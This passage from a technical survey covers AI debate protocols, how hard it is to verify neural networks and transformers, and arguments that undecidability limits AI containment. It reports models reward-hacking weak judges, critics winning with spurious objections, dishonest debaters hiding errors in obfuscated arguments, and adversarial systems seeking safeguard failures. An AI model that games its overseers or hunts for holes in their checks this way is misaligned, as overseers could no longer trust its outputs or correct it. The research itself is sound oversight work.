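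A small game shows why one line can be enough. Alice chooses true or false for A, then Bob chooses for B, then Alice chooses for C. Alice wins if this formula comes out true:

(A or C) and (B or not C) and (not B or C)

The question is whether Alice can win however Bob plays. She can, by making A true and then copying Bob's choice. If she starts by making A false, Bob makes B false and she loses, because the first clause needs C to be true and the second needs it to be false.

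The judge only has to read the three values from one finished game and check three clauses. Alice can always win by playing perfectly if the right answer is "yes", and Bob can if it is "no". So when both play perfectly, the winner of a single game reveals the answer. With 100 alternating choices, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible endings, but the judge still reads only 100 values.

Deciding who wins such games is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, so debate with perfect players and a polynomial-time judge covers all of PSPACE. Shorter debates cover less. A judge who works alone can answer questions in P, and one who hears a single statement can answer questions in NP. A statement and a reply are enough for questions such as "is there a destination that no other destination beats?" Each further statement adds a level of the polynomial hierarchy. This reasoning still works if the judge consults a human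 at the end, because the human only has to assess the one line of argument that the debaters produced.

But Alice had to look ahead to know that A must be true, and in a game of 100 moves looking ahead may take exponential time. Irving and colleagues therefore give the debaters unlimited computing power, and they call the theorem an analogy. They use counting primes as an example. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. Bob makes her split the total, and she says 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 upwards. Bob knows that the upper half contains only 10, so he disputes that half and Alice splits it again. After at most seven splits they disagree about one number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. For a range up to 10¹⁰⁰, 333 splits would be enough, but Bob would need to know the true count in each half.

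### Flaws that neither side can locate

Bob may know that Alice's total is wrong without knowing which half contains the error. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into this difficulty in 2020, when they tested debate on physics questions with people as debaters and judges. *Debate update* describes how they first closed several simpler loopholes. For example, some debaters made an ambiguous statement early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Barnes and Christiano remedied this with cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater that does not know how the debate continued.

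After all the repairs, a dishonest debater could still often construct a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument and illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. The dishonest debater picks some X and argues that the number has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has no prime factors. The honest debater knows that one of the two claims is false, because a fast test shows that the number is not prime. But identifying the false claim each time the debate splits would amount to factoring the number.

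The honest debater can say "one of your steps must be wrong", but a dishonest opponent can say the same about a correct argument. In both cases the judge sees a long chain of steps, and almost every step anyone checks is true. If one step in a million is false, checking a thousand at random has about a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano do not think the factoring example itself would fool anyone, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. Their physics examples are harder to dismiss. To build one, a debater chooses a plausible subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then does the same with more subclaims. If the answer is wrong and the chances are independent, ten such subclaims will all be true only about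 once in 1,024 attempts. The argument for a wrong answer therefore almost certainly contains a false premise, but the debater does not know which one it is.

This makes the 2018 theorem much less promising. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, a modest extension of NP. Claims in MA have a short certificate that a checker can confirm with the help of random coin tosses. They also think many sound expert judgements fall outside MA. An expert may be rightly confident because of long experience, yet unable to write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

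### Writing out every step

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out every step of her argument, in such detail that a person with enough time could check them all. Bob goes through the steps and names one that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob never has to factor anything, because he can see an error as soon as he reaches it. The protocol is called doubly efficient because both debaters run in polynomial time and the judge does much less work still.

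Brown-Cohen and colleagues are concerned with tasks such as drafting contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and no expert can read a whole contract for every training example. They model the argument as a computation of T steps, some of which involve asking a human a question of length l. Their main theorems give the following resource requirements, up to constant factors.

| Setting | Each honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
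|---|---|---|---|
| The computation needs an amount S of memory | T log T | S log T | A fixed number |
| Debaters and judge can also cross-examine separate copies of each debater | T log T | l log T | A fixed number |
| As in the row above, but human answers vary at random and the result has sensitivity K | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

If human answers are fixed, the honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If they vary, the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes errors rarer. The theorems also apply when Alice proposes the solution herself, provided she can write out an argument for it that a person could check.

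K measures sensitivity. If the chance of each human answer shifts by at most one percentage point, the chance of the final result shifts by at most K points. The protocol saves work only when K is much smaller than the square root of T. The number of human ratings per dispute is fixed, but with the constants printed in the paper it is in the millions even when K is 1. Proofs of this kind rarely aim for small constants, though, and the accompanying Lean version uses different ones.

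The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice carries out the review and, for each study she leaves out, estimates how likely a person is to say that it has a clear methodological flaw. If she says 75 per cent for one study and Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if close to three-quarters of them say it has such a flaw.

The method can require very long arguments. For a large change to a program, Alice would have to supply documentation that answers every plausible criticism in advance. The method cannot check an answer if no written argument of feasible length supports it.

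### Giving odds on each part

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a protocol that goes back to splitting claims and spares Bob from having to find the flaw. The main theorem of the first version contained an error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, corrected it in July 2026 with a new definition of stability, the condition on which the theorem depends. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator:

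1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. The protocol compares Bob's earlier probability for the whole claim with the one that his new figures imply. Alice gains if she correctly said whether the earlier figure was too high or too low, and loses if she had the direction wrong.
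5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with that subclaim as the new claim.
6. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new figures.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number has no factor in a certain range, and splits the range into ten parts. Both she and Bob know that exactly one part contains a factor, but neither knows which. Bob gives each part a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor, and adds that exactly one part must contain one. He therefore gives Alice's overall claim a probability of zero, although he has not located the factor. If Alice picks a part and says that 90 per cent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing.

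The rule makes it harder for an honest Alice to succeed. If her argument is a chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold, Bob can give each step a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the single false one. Each probability is nearly right, but together they imply that a true conclusion is false. The theorem therefore guarantees success for an honest Alice only when she has a stable argument. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. For the chain of 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000.

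A claim about what most studies show is much more stable. Suppose that 800 of 1,200 studies find a drug effective. About 200 of the 800 would have to be wrong for that majority to disappear. If each has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least 200 are wrong is at most 4 per cent, even if their errors are linked, so ρ is 4.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in a debate with d levels of splitting, an honest Alice who knows the answers to all her subclaims, and whose argument is stable, earns on average at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on almost every question, whatever Bob does. They also prove that for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob of limited size can hold her average earnings to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Against such a Bob, an Alice who is right 60 per cent of the time earns at most about 60 per cent of what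 an honest Alice is guaranteed. So if Alice chooses her best strategy knowing that Bob will respond as well as he can, she answers nearly all questions correctly.

The guarantee against a dishonest Alice does not require stability, because the protocol rejects fragile arguments. These include some correct ones, such as long mathematical proofs, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking such parts of an argument in Lean.

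Bob's size is limited, but the limit can be very large. The bound contains the factor 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims per round, which is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the honest Alice's guaranteed earnings are 1/4,096. Bob's errors have to be smaller than that, and his size grows with the inverse square of the error he may make. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him by a procedure that needs the true answers. Nobody could carry out that procedure, so Bob would have to be found through training.

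Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two systems of equal ability, one of which tells the truth. They show that one prover is enough when the result is stable, meaning that it would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human answers changed. A false result then requires many false answers, and spot checks are likely to find at least one. If at least 5 per cent of the answers have to be wrong, 100 random checks miss them all only about 0.6 per cent of the time. The method also needs a way to stop the prover from changing its answers after it sees the questions. It cannot help with the contract in which one comma matters, but debate can, because a debater who spots the comma can point to it.

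### Judges, questions and training

All the debate protocols depend on a human correctly judging some small question at the end. Random errors do limited harm, since several people can answer and the majority can decide. Errors that most people share are worse, because training then rewards debaters for agreeing with the mistake. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, for example, which Irving and colleagues raised as a concern in 2018. They also asked whether a layperson could judge a dispute about one lemma (an intermediate result) in a proof with thousands of pages of unfamiliar mathematics. If the debaters narrow the dispute to one inference, the judge may be able to confirm it from its logical form alone, but nobody knows how often real disputes can be narrowed this far.

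The protocols also assume that a question can be divided into parts that a person can judge. This assumption suits a sum, a program trace or a review with written rules better than a forecast or a moral question, where the weight of each consideration may depend on all the others. Irving and colleagues propose that one debater summarize the evidence as a whole and the other attack any part of that summary. They say that this works when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but that they do not know whether it works in general.

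Finally, the theorems assume players who have already found good strategies, and training may not produce such players. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both systems learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and then lose to whichever one starts lying again first. Prover-estimator debate also requires Bob to adapt fully to Alice's current strategy before she changes it.

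### Experiments with human and model judges

Early experiments gave mixed results. In 2018 Irving and colleagues let two debaters choose which six pixels of a handwritten digit to reveal to a weak image classifier, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. In 2022 short debates about a story did not make human judges more accurate. Later studies found clear gains when the debaters could read the story and the judge could not, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used the same arrangement. But those gains could come from debaters quoting passages that the judge had not seen, so they are weaker evidence that debate helps a judge who has all the material and finds it hard to assess.

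In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people across five experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief. In the debate condition, participants chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single system argued for one answer and participants could ask it questions. Accuracy there went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that chance could easily explain.

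The debate result is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it should be read with care because the judges started below chance. Guessing between two options gives 50 per cent, so judges who began at 41.3 per cent would have gained more than eight points by guessing the second time. They ended less than eight points above guessing. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but their test gives p = 1.0 for this rise and so does not support it. A weighted combination of several judges' verdicts did better than single judges and raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

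Model judges gained less. When no false belief had been induced, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. When groups of similar model judges discussed the case, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. The pattern reversed in groups of different models.

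Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such differences in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They had a weaker model judge whether a stronger model's answers to 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles were correct. The stronger model also served as a critic, which read each answer and could agree or disagree with it. The judge's score was the average of how well it recognised correct answers and how well it recognised incorrect ones. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy for three of five pairs of models, and made no measurable difference for the other two.

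The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of testing them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They also found no measurable benefit from further rounds of rebuttal. Almost all of the benefit came from a single objection that the judge could confirm, such as an input on which the program fails. Such an objection is an ordinary NP certificate, so these results give little evidence about the long alternating debates that the PSPACE theorem requires.

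Training is a harder test than judging because a system in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge's weights stayed fixed, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress. In the baseline, the judge rewarded the solutions it judged correct. In debate, the model that wrote the solutions also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

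The baseline's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge kept roughly its initial reliability for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7 per cent against 72.6 for the baseline. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training. A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but adding a round in which the solver answered the critic made up for this. This is some evidence for longer debates, but it comes from one subject and one family of models.

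The critic can exploit the judge too. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on length, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct. In a similar experiment the same year, Wells and colleagues also found that critics learned to win with spurious objections even as the solutions improved. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to this by default. They prevented it by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also leaves the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

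## The view that checking a whole neural network is intractable

Debate and related protocols check one answer at a time, but a developer deciding whether to release a system also needs to know about the answers it has not given yet. The strongest case that checking these is intractable rests on theorems about neural networks of fixed size, without loops or unlimited memory. Such a network finishes every calculation in the same number of steps, and anyone may inspect its weights. Even so, deciding whether some input makes it violate its specification is as hard as solving 3-SAT.

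### Networks and violating inputs

The theorem is about ReLU networks. Each unit in such a network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, then adds the results and a constant. It outputs the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. For example, ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−2) is 0.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied the problem for a prototype system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units, take in the speed and course of two aircraft and recommend whether to turn. The team wanted to prove, among other properties, that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course.

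The specification generally consists of linear inequalities that define which inputs it covers and which outputs it forbids. An input violates the specification if it is covered and leads to a forbidden output. Katz and colleagues built a tool that proved several properties of the aircraft networks, but also argued that finding a violating input is NP-complete in general.

### Building a network from a formula

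The proof that the problem is NP-hard translates any 3-SAT formula into a network and a specification, so that a violating input exists exactly when the formula has a solution. Each variable becomes one input of the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The rest of the network has four kinds of parts:

1. "Not A" becomes 1 − a, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1.
2. A clause whose three terms have the values a, b and c becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c). If all three are 0, this gives 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause gets the value 1, however many of its terms are true.
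3. A final unit adds up the clauses. The total equals the number of clauses only if every clause holds.
4. For each input x, a pair of units computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), where ε is a positive number no larger than ½. This equals ε only when x is 0 or 1.

The specification forbids exactly one kind of output, in which the total equals the number of clauses and every pair gives ε.

The pairs are necessary because a network accepts fractions as inputs. For example, the formula containing all eight clauses that three variables can form has no solution. But if a, b and c are all ½, the three terms of each clause add up to 1½, so every clause gets the value 1 and the total is 8. Without the pairs, this would be a violating input. With ε = ½, each pair gives 0 at x = ½ instead of the required ½, which rules this input out.

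Here is the whole construction for a formula with two clauses, (A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D), again with ε = ½:

| Input (a, b, c, d) | First clause | Second clause | Total | Pairs | Violating input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 − ReLU(1 − 1 − 0 − 0) = 1 | 1 − ReLU(1 − 0 − 1 − 0) = 1 | 2 | ½ each | Yes |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 − ReLU(1 − 1 − 0 − 1) = 1 | 1 − ReLU(1 − 0 − 0 − 0) = 0 | 1 | ½ each | No |
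| ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1 − ReLU(1 − 1½) = 1 | 1 − ReLU(1 − 1½) = 1 | 2 | 0 each | No |

In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired a mistake in the proof that Katz and colleagues printed. The printed version requires only that each pair give a value between 0 and ε, which is true for every x between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.05, for instance, a pair gives 0 at x = ½, so the eight impossible clauses would pass. Requiring the exact value fixes this.

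Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer of ReLU units and a single output. The output adds up the pairs, with ε = ½, and subtracts ReLU(1 − a − b − c) for each clause, which is 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, and inputs between 0 and 1, the output can reach 50 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. This network has 600 ReLU units, twice as many as one of the aircraft networks. They proved separately that the problem stays NP-hard even if all weights and constants are limited to three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

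### A certificate for failure

To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues proposed the violating input as the certificate, since anyone can check it by running the network. Sälzer and Lange noticed that, because the inputs are real numbers, this argument does not rule out a network whose only violating inputs have too many digits to write down.

They closed the gap with a different certificate, a list of which ReLU units have a positive total. Given this list, a checker can replace each ReLU with either "pass the total on" or "output zero". The network then becomes a linear formula, and searching for a violating input becomes a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. By a standard theorem, a linear program that has a solution has one with a polynomial number of digits, so a violating input can serve as a short certificate after all.

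The difficulty comes from the number of on/off patterns among the ReLU units. An aircraft network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, though each one is easy to check. If the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit, the whole problem is in P, however many inputs the network has.

The safety question is whether the network has no violating input, so it is coNP-complete. The earlier argument about programs therefore also applies to plain feed-forward networks. Unless NP equals coNP, no form of short certificate covers every safe network.

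A particular network can still have a short safety proof, as the program that capped its speed at 30 did. A network can cap its output the same way if its last step computes 30 − ReLU(30 − x), which never exceeds 30.

Counting the inputs that fail is harder than determining whether any do. In the reduction above, every satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one violating input, so counting violating inputs is at least as hard as counting satisfying assignments. Such counting problems form the class #P. A fast method for the hardest problems in #P would give fast methods for every problem in NP and coNP and, by a theorem of Seinosuke Toda, for every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. Estimating a failure rate is much easier, because a tester can run the network on a random sample of inputs.

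### Networks that read long inputs

Developers often quantise networks, meaning that they store each number with only a few bits. For a feed-forward network, the problem stays in NP as long as the specification is quick to evaluate, because a violating input is a short string of bits that one run of the network can confirm. The problem also stays NP-hard, because the reduction uses only halves and whole numbers no larger than the number of clauses.

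Checking falls in a higher complexity class when the network can read inputs of any length. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal state. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) points out that if this state consists of D numbers with k bits each, the network is a finite automaton with at most 2ᵏᴰ states. With 100 numbers of 8 bits each, the limit is 2⁸⁰⁰ states. The network is then like the controller with a fixed memory in the PSPACE row of the ladder, where even a failure may have no certificate short enough to read.

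Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, use a mechanism called attention. For every position in a text, the network scores the other positions and brings in information from those with high scores. Language models normally use softmax attention, which blends information from many positions. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that theorists sometimes replace it with a simpler rule called unique hard attention. Under this rule, each position receives information only from the position with the highest score, and ties go to the leftmost or the rightmost one.

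Bergsträßer and colleagues studied transformers of this kind that accept or reject texts of any length. Their main theorem is that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete. If "accept" stands for misbehaviour, this is the problem of deciding whether any text makes the network misbehave.

The proof relies on the fact that a small transformer can check a very long text. Suppose a text consists of blocks, each with a four-digit binary number and a letter, and the numbers run from 0000 to 1111. Attention can compare each number with the one before it and confirm that it is larger by one. A text that passes must contain 16 blocks. With N-digit numbers, it must contain 2ᴺ blocks, although the transformer's size grows only polynomially with N.

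The text can then start again at 0000, with each full count forming one row of a grid. Attention can also compare a block with the most recent block that has the same number, which is directly above it. A row can therefore represent the memory of a computer with 2ᴺ cells, and the next row the same memory one step later. The transformer accepts a text only if it records a correct run of this computer up to a chosen final state. Deciding whether such a text exists therefore means determining whether a computer with exponential memory reaches that state.

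Bergsträßer and colleagues describe transformers whose size is polynomial in n and whose shortest accepted text has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ when n = 10. They also prove that deciding whether two of these transformers accept the same texts is EXPSPACE-complete, so no efficient method can confirm in every case that an update has left a network's behaviour unchanged. Unlike the coNP result, these results do not depend on an unproved conjecture, because some problems in EXPSPACE provably need exponential memory.

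But nobody will ever type a prompt of 10³⁰⁸ symbols, and language models have a limit on how much text they can take in. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) proved in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that with a length limit the problem is NP-complete if the limit is measured by the number of symbols it allows, and NEXPTIME-complete if it is measured by the number of digits needed to write it down. (NEXPTIME resembles NP, but its certificates may be exponentially long.) For example, a limit of 1,000,000 symbols takes only seven digits to write down, so a violating text of a million symbols is exponentially long by the second measure. For oversight, NP is the more informative answer, because the network has to process the million symbols anyway, and a tester who can run it on a text of that length can confirm a failure.

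*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) contains a similar result for transformers in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, a design closer to a chatbot's. With a limit on length, deciding whether such a network never produces a certain output is coNP-complete, even with two attention layers and no ReLU units. Attention alone can therefore make the problem hard, without the on–off patterns of ReLU units.

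The following table gives the assumptions behind each result. In every row, the question is whether any input leads to a forbidden output.

| Network | Inputs | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network with exact rational weights (Sälzer and Lange) | Lists of real numbers that satisfy given linear inequalities | NP-complete |
| Transformer with finite-precision arithmetic and two causal attention layers of one head each (*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*) | Texts of limited length that a given finite automaton accepts | NP-complete |
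| Transformer encoders that include hard attention, scoring by a ReLU network and expressive position codes (Sälzer and colleagues) | Texts up to a limit written as a number | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Transformer encoder with fixed-width arithmetic and arbitrary position codes (Sälzer and colleagues) | Texts of any length | Decidable, but at least NEXPTIME-hard |
| Transformer with unique hard attention, whose only position information comes from masks and tie-breaking (Bergsträßer and colleagues) | Texts of any length | EXPSPACE-complete |

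None of these rows describes a language model that writes out its reasoning at unlimited length before answering. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves that such a model can imitate any computer program. Questions about it can therefore be undecidable.

### Yao's alignment trap

Some writers conclude from results of this kind that nobody can make advanced AI safe. Yao (2025) gives the most sweeping version in *The Alignment Trap*. He argues that more capable systems can do more damage, so society will tolerate fewer errors from them. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails once in a billion decisions would fail every 11.6 days. Meanwhile, he argues, verifying such a low error rate becomes intractable.

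His main complexity theorem is that verifying the safety of a sufficiently expressive system is coNP-complete. The proof uses almost the same construction as the earlier argument about programs. It turns a formula with m variables into a system that misbehaves exactly when its m inputs make the formula false.

Yao defines expressiveness as the ability to fit any pattern of safe and unsafe outputs on m different inputs. But the proof needs a system that can evaluate any formula with m variables, and such a formula has 2ᵐ possible inputs. With 20 variables, that is more than a million inputs, of which the definition covers only 20. This gap is easy to repair because ReLU networks can evaluate formulas without being much larger than the formulas themselves. The repaired theorem holds, but for ReLU networks it adds little to the earlier result.

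Yao also claims that the theorem holds when people tolerate some errors, which would make it much more relevant to practice. But his proof covers only tolerances below 1 in 2ᵐ. Since there are 2ᵐ inputs, a single failure gives an error rate of 1 in 2ᵐ, so any tolerance below that still requires perfect safety.

He concludes that a tolerance of one in a billion falls within the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system, but the proof does not support this. One in a billion is below 1 in 2ᵐ only if the system has fewer than a billion possible inputs, and in that case a tester could try them all. With more inputs, a tester can use random samples. If three billion random tests produce no failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion. At 1,000 decisions a second, that takes about five weeks. Deciding whether a borderline system's failure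 rate is just above or just below the tolerance could still be very hard, because it involves counting, but few safety decisions need that precision.

Random testing also has serious limits. The tests must resemble the situations in which people will use the system, and the tester must be able to recognise every failure. Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a capable system with bad objectives looks for the rare cases in which its safeguards fail, rather than meeting inputs at random.

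This is his best argument, but the hardness theorem supports it less than he suggests. An adversary looking for a violating input faces the same NP-hard search as the tester, so if the search is too hard for the tester, it may also be too hard for the adversary. The adversary has an advantage if it has far more computing power, can make many more attempts, or already knows the input because it planted the fault. An overseer should worry about all these possibilities, but they depend on facts about the adversary that the theorem does not address.

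Other parts of Yao's paper are weaker. He claims that robustly safe ReLU networks have measure zero, which would mean that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of producing one. The proof slightly changes a safe network's weights to reduce its safety margin. But it also assumes that the margin changes continuously with the weights, so if a network has more margin than it needs, all networks with close enough weights are also safe, and together they have positive measure. In Yao's own experiment with 50,000 random linear policies, 0.372 per cent met a looser standard of safety, a hazard probability below 1 per cent.

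A further theorem is supposed to extend such results from perfect safety to any positive error tolerance. But its proof treats systems with an error of at most 1 per cent, for example, as a subset of those with an error of at most half a per cent, when the reverse is true. His calculation that only a tiny fraction of policies is safe also assumes that exactly one policy is safe, but a system that can respond harmlessly in many ways has many safe policies.

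Yao ends by calling AI development a form of engineering malpractice, and states that no system can be both AI and safety-critical. The collision-avoidance neural networks that Katz and colleagues examined are a counterexample to the strong version of that claim. Researchers proved several safety properties of these networks, though not that the aircraft as a whole would be safe. Yao's complexity argument still establishes a weaker claim, that no fast method can certify every safe system if P ≠ NP. He leaves room for certifying particular systems, since one of the responses he lists is to build systems that are safe by construction.

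### Großmann's argument that alignment is not solvable

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses the same theorems more cautiously. He considers three ways a developer might make sure a system meets a stated target: verify the finished system, monitor it while people use it, or train it to meet the target from the start. He argues that each has limits, and concludes that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment in open-ended conditions.

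On verification, Großmann cites the results for ReLU networks and transformers, along with Yao's theorem. He also cites a 2026 paper by Agarwal that applies these results directly to alignment. According to Großmann, Agarwal shows that deciding whether a system has a non-trivial alignment property on all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for systems that can imitate any program. Agarwal also shows that a finite number of observations cannot in general certify such a property when the possible inputs are unlimited.

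The result for feed-forward networks is plausible given the reduction from 3-SAT, but it doesn't make every property hard to check. It can be very hard to prove that a network's output never reaches 50, but it is easy to prove that the output never exceeds 30 if the network ends with 30 − ReLU(30 − x), which caps the output at 30. The point about observations applies to a tester who only watches what the system does. Someone who can read the weights may be able to prove a statement about infinitely many inputs at once, as Katz and colleagues did for ranges of aircraft speeds and positions.

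Monitoring does not always avoid the problem, even though a monitor only has to judge the inputs that actually occur. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models have faults that no efficient test can find, and some have harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones. Großmann attributes the result on filters to Ball and colleagues (2026). Yao claims a related theorem about faults that remain after any attempt to align the system, but the system in his proof misbehaves on about half of all inputs, so twenty random tests would fail to detect the misbehavior only about once in a million attempts.

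For training, Großmann relies more on experiments than on complexity theory. Developers train systems on examples, ratings or written principles that only imperfectly represent what people want, so strong optimisation can produce systems that score well without doing it. He cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues in which further optimisation first improved performance on the true objective and then worsened it. This evidence concerns current training methods and, unlike a theorem, might not hold for better ones.

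Großmann acknowledges that the complexity results concern the worst case and that particular systems or properties may be easy to verify. The theorems support his claim that no general procedure can certify alignment, but not the stronger claim in his title, that alignment is not solvable. Christiano's reply about the contractor's code applies here too, because a developer does not have to accept arbitrary networks and needs only one good system with evidence that it is good.

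The theorems also do not rule out a cautious checker that is sound but not complete. Sälzer and colleagues note that their undecidability result excludes only methods that are automatic, sound and complete at once. The usefulness of a cautious checker would depend on how many good networks it accepts, which worst-case theorems do not measure. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformer that cannot count as high as the ones in their proof, since the safety of such networks might be easier to check. They have already found that the problem drops from EXPSPACE-complete to at most NEXPTIME, which is still far from practical, if every attention layer draws only on earlier positions and resolves ties in favour of the leftmost.

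A pessimist can answer that training, rather than a developer, sets the weights of a large language model, and that nothing in ordinary training favours networks whose safety has a short proof. Nor does anyone know how to add a final layer that prevents deception in the way that 30 − ReLU(30 − x) prevents an output above 30. This is a strong reply, but as with Wentworth's refrigerator, the difficulty it describes arises before any question of complexity. All the theorems in this section assume an exact specification, and Großmann himself argues that human values do not provide one.

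## Undecidability and what it does and does not rule out

A checker with enough time could try every case for a network of fixed size and inputs of limited length. But some questions about programs with unlimited memory are undecidable, so no checker can answer them correctly for every program, however much time it has. Several writers conclude from such results that nobody can be sure an advanced AI system is safe. The classical theorems behind their arguments do not depend on unproved conjectures such as P ≠ NP, so the dispute is over what follows from the theorems.

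### From halting to Rice's theorem

Turing's result has a short proof. Suppose a program H could read any program and any input, and always report correctly whether the program would stop on that input. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own text. D loops forever if H reports that p stops, and stops if H reports that p runs forever. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H reports about it, so H is wrong and no such H can exist.

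In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result from stopping to almost everything a program does. For example, no general method can determine whether a program correctly adds any two numbers. Given a program M and an input w, we can write a new program that first runs M on w, ignores the result, and then adds its own two inputs. The new program adds correctly if M stops on w, and never answers if M runs forever. A method for identifying which programs add correctly would therefore also solve the halting problem.

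The same trick works for any non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. If a program that never answers lacks the property, we replace the adding step with a program that has it, and otherwise with one that lacks it.

Rice's theorem applies only if the method must handle every program, must always finish with the right answer, and must check a property that depends only on what the program computes. Whether a program has fewer than 100 lines is easy to check because it depends on the program's text. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that the theorem cannot in general settle whether someone can decide if a machine is intelligent, contained or moral. The theorem does not cover traits that depend on more than the program. For example, if two machines run the same code but one is connected to a screen and the other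 to a power station, only the second may be dangerous.

### Predicting harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, assume that a superintelligent system can run any program on any input and has at least one operation, HarmHumans, that harms people and finishes in finite time. They count the system as containable only if some control procedure blocks every run that would harm humans and allows all others.

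Their proof uses the kind of program described earlier, which takes a forbidden action just before it stops. The program runs another program T on an input I and then calls HarmHumans, so it harms people if and only if T stops. Therefore, no procedure can predict harm in every case.

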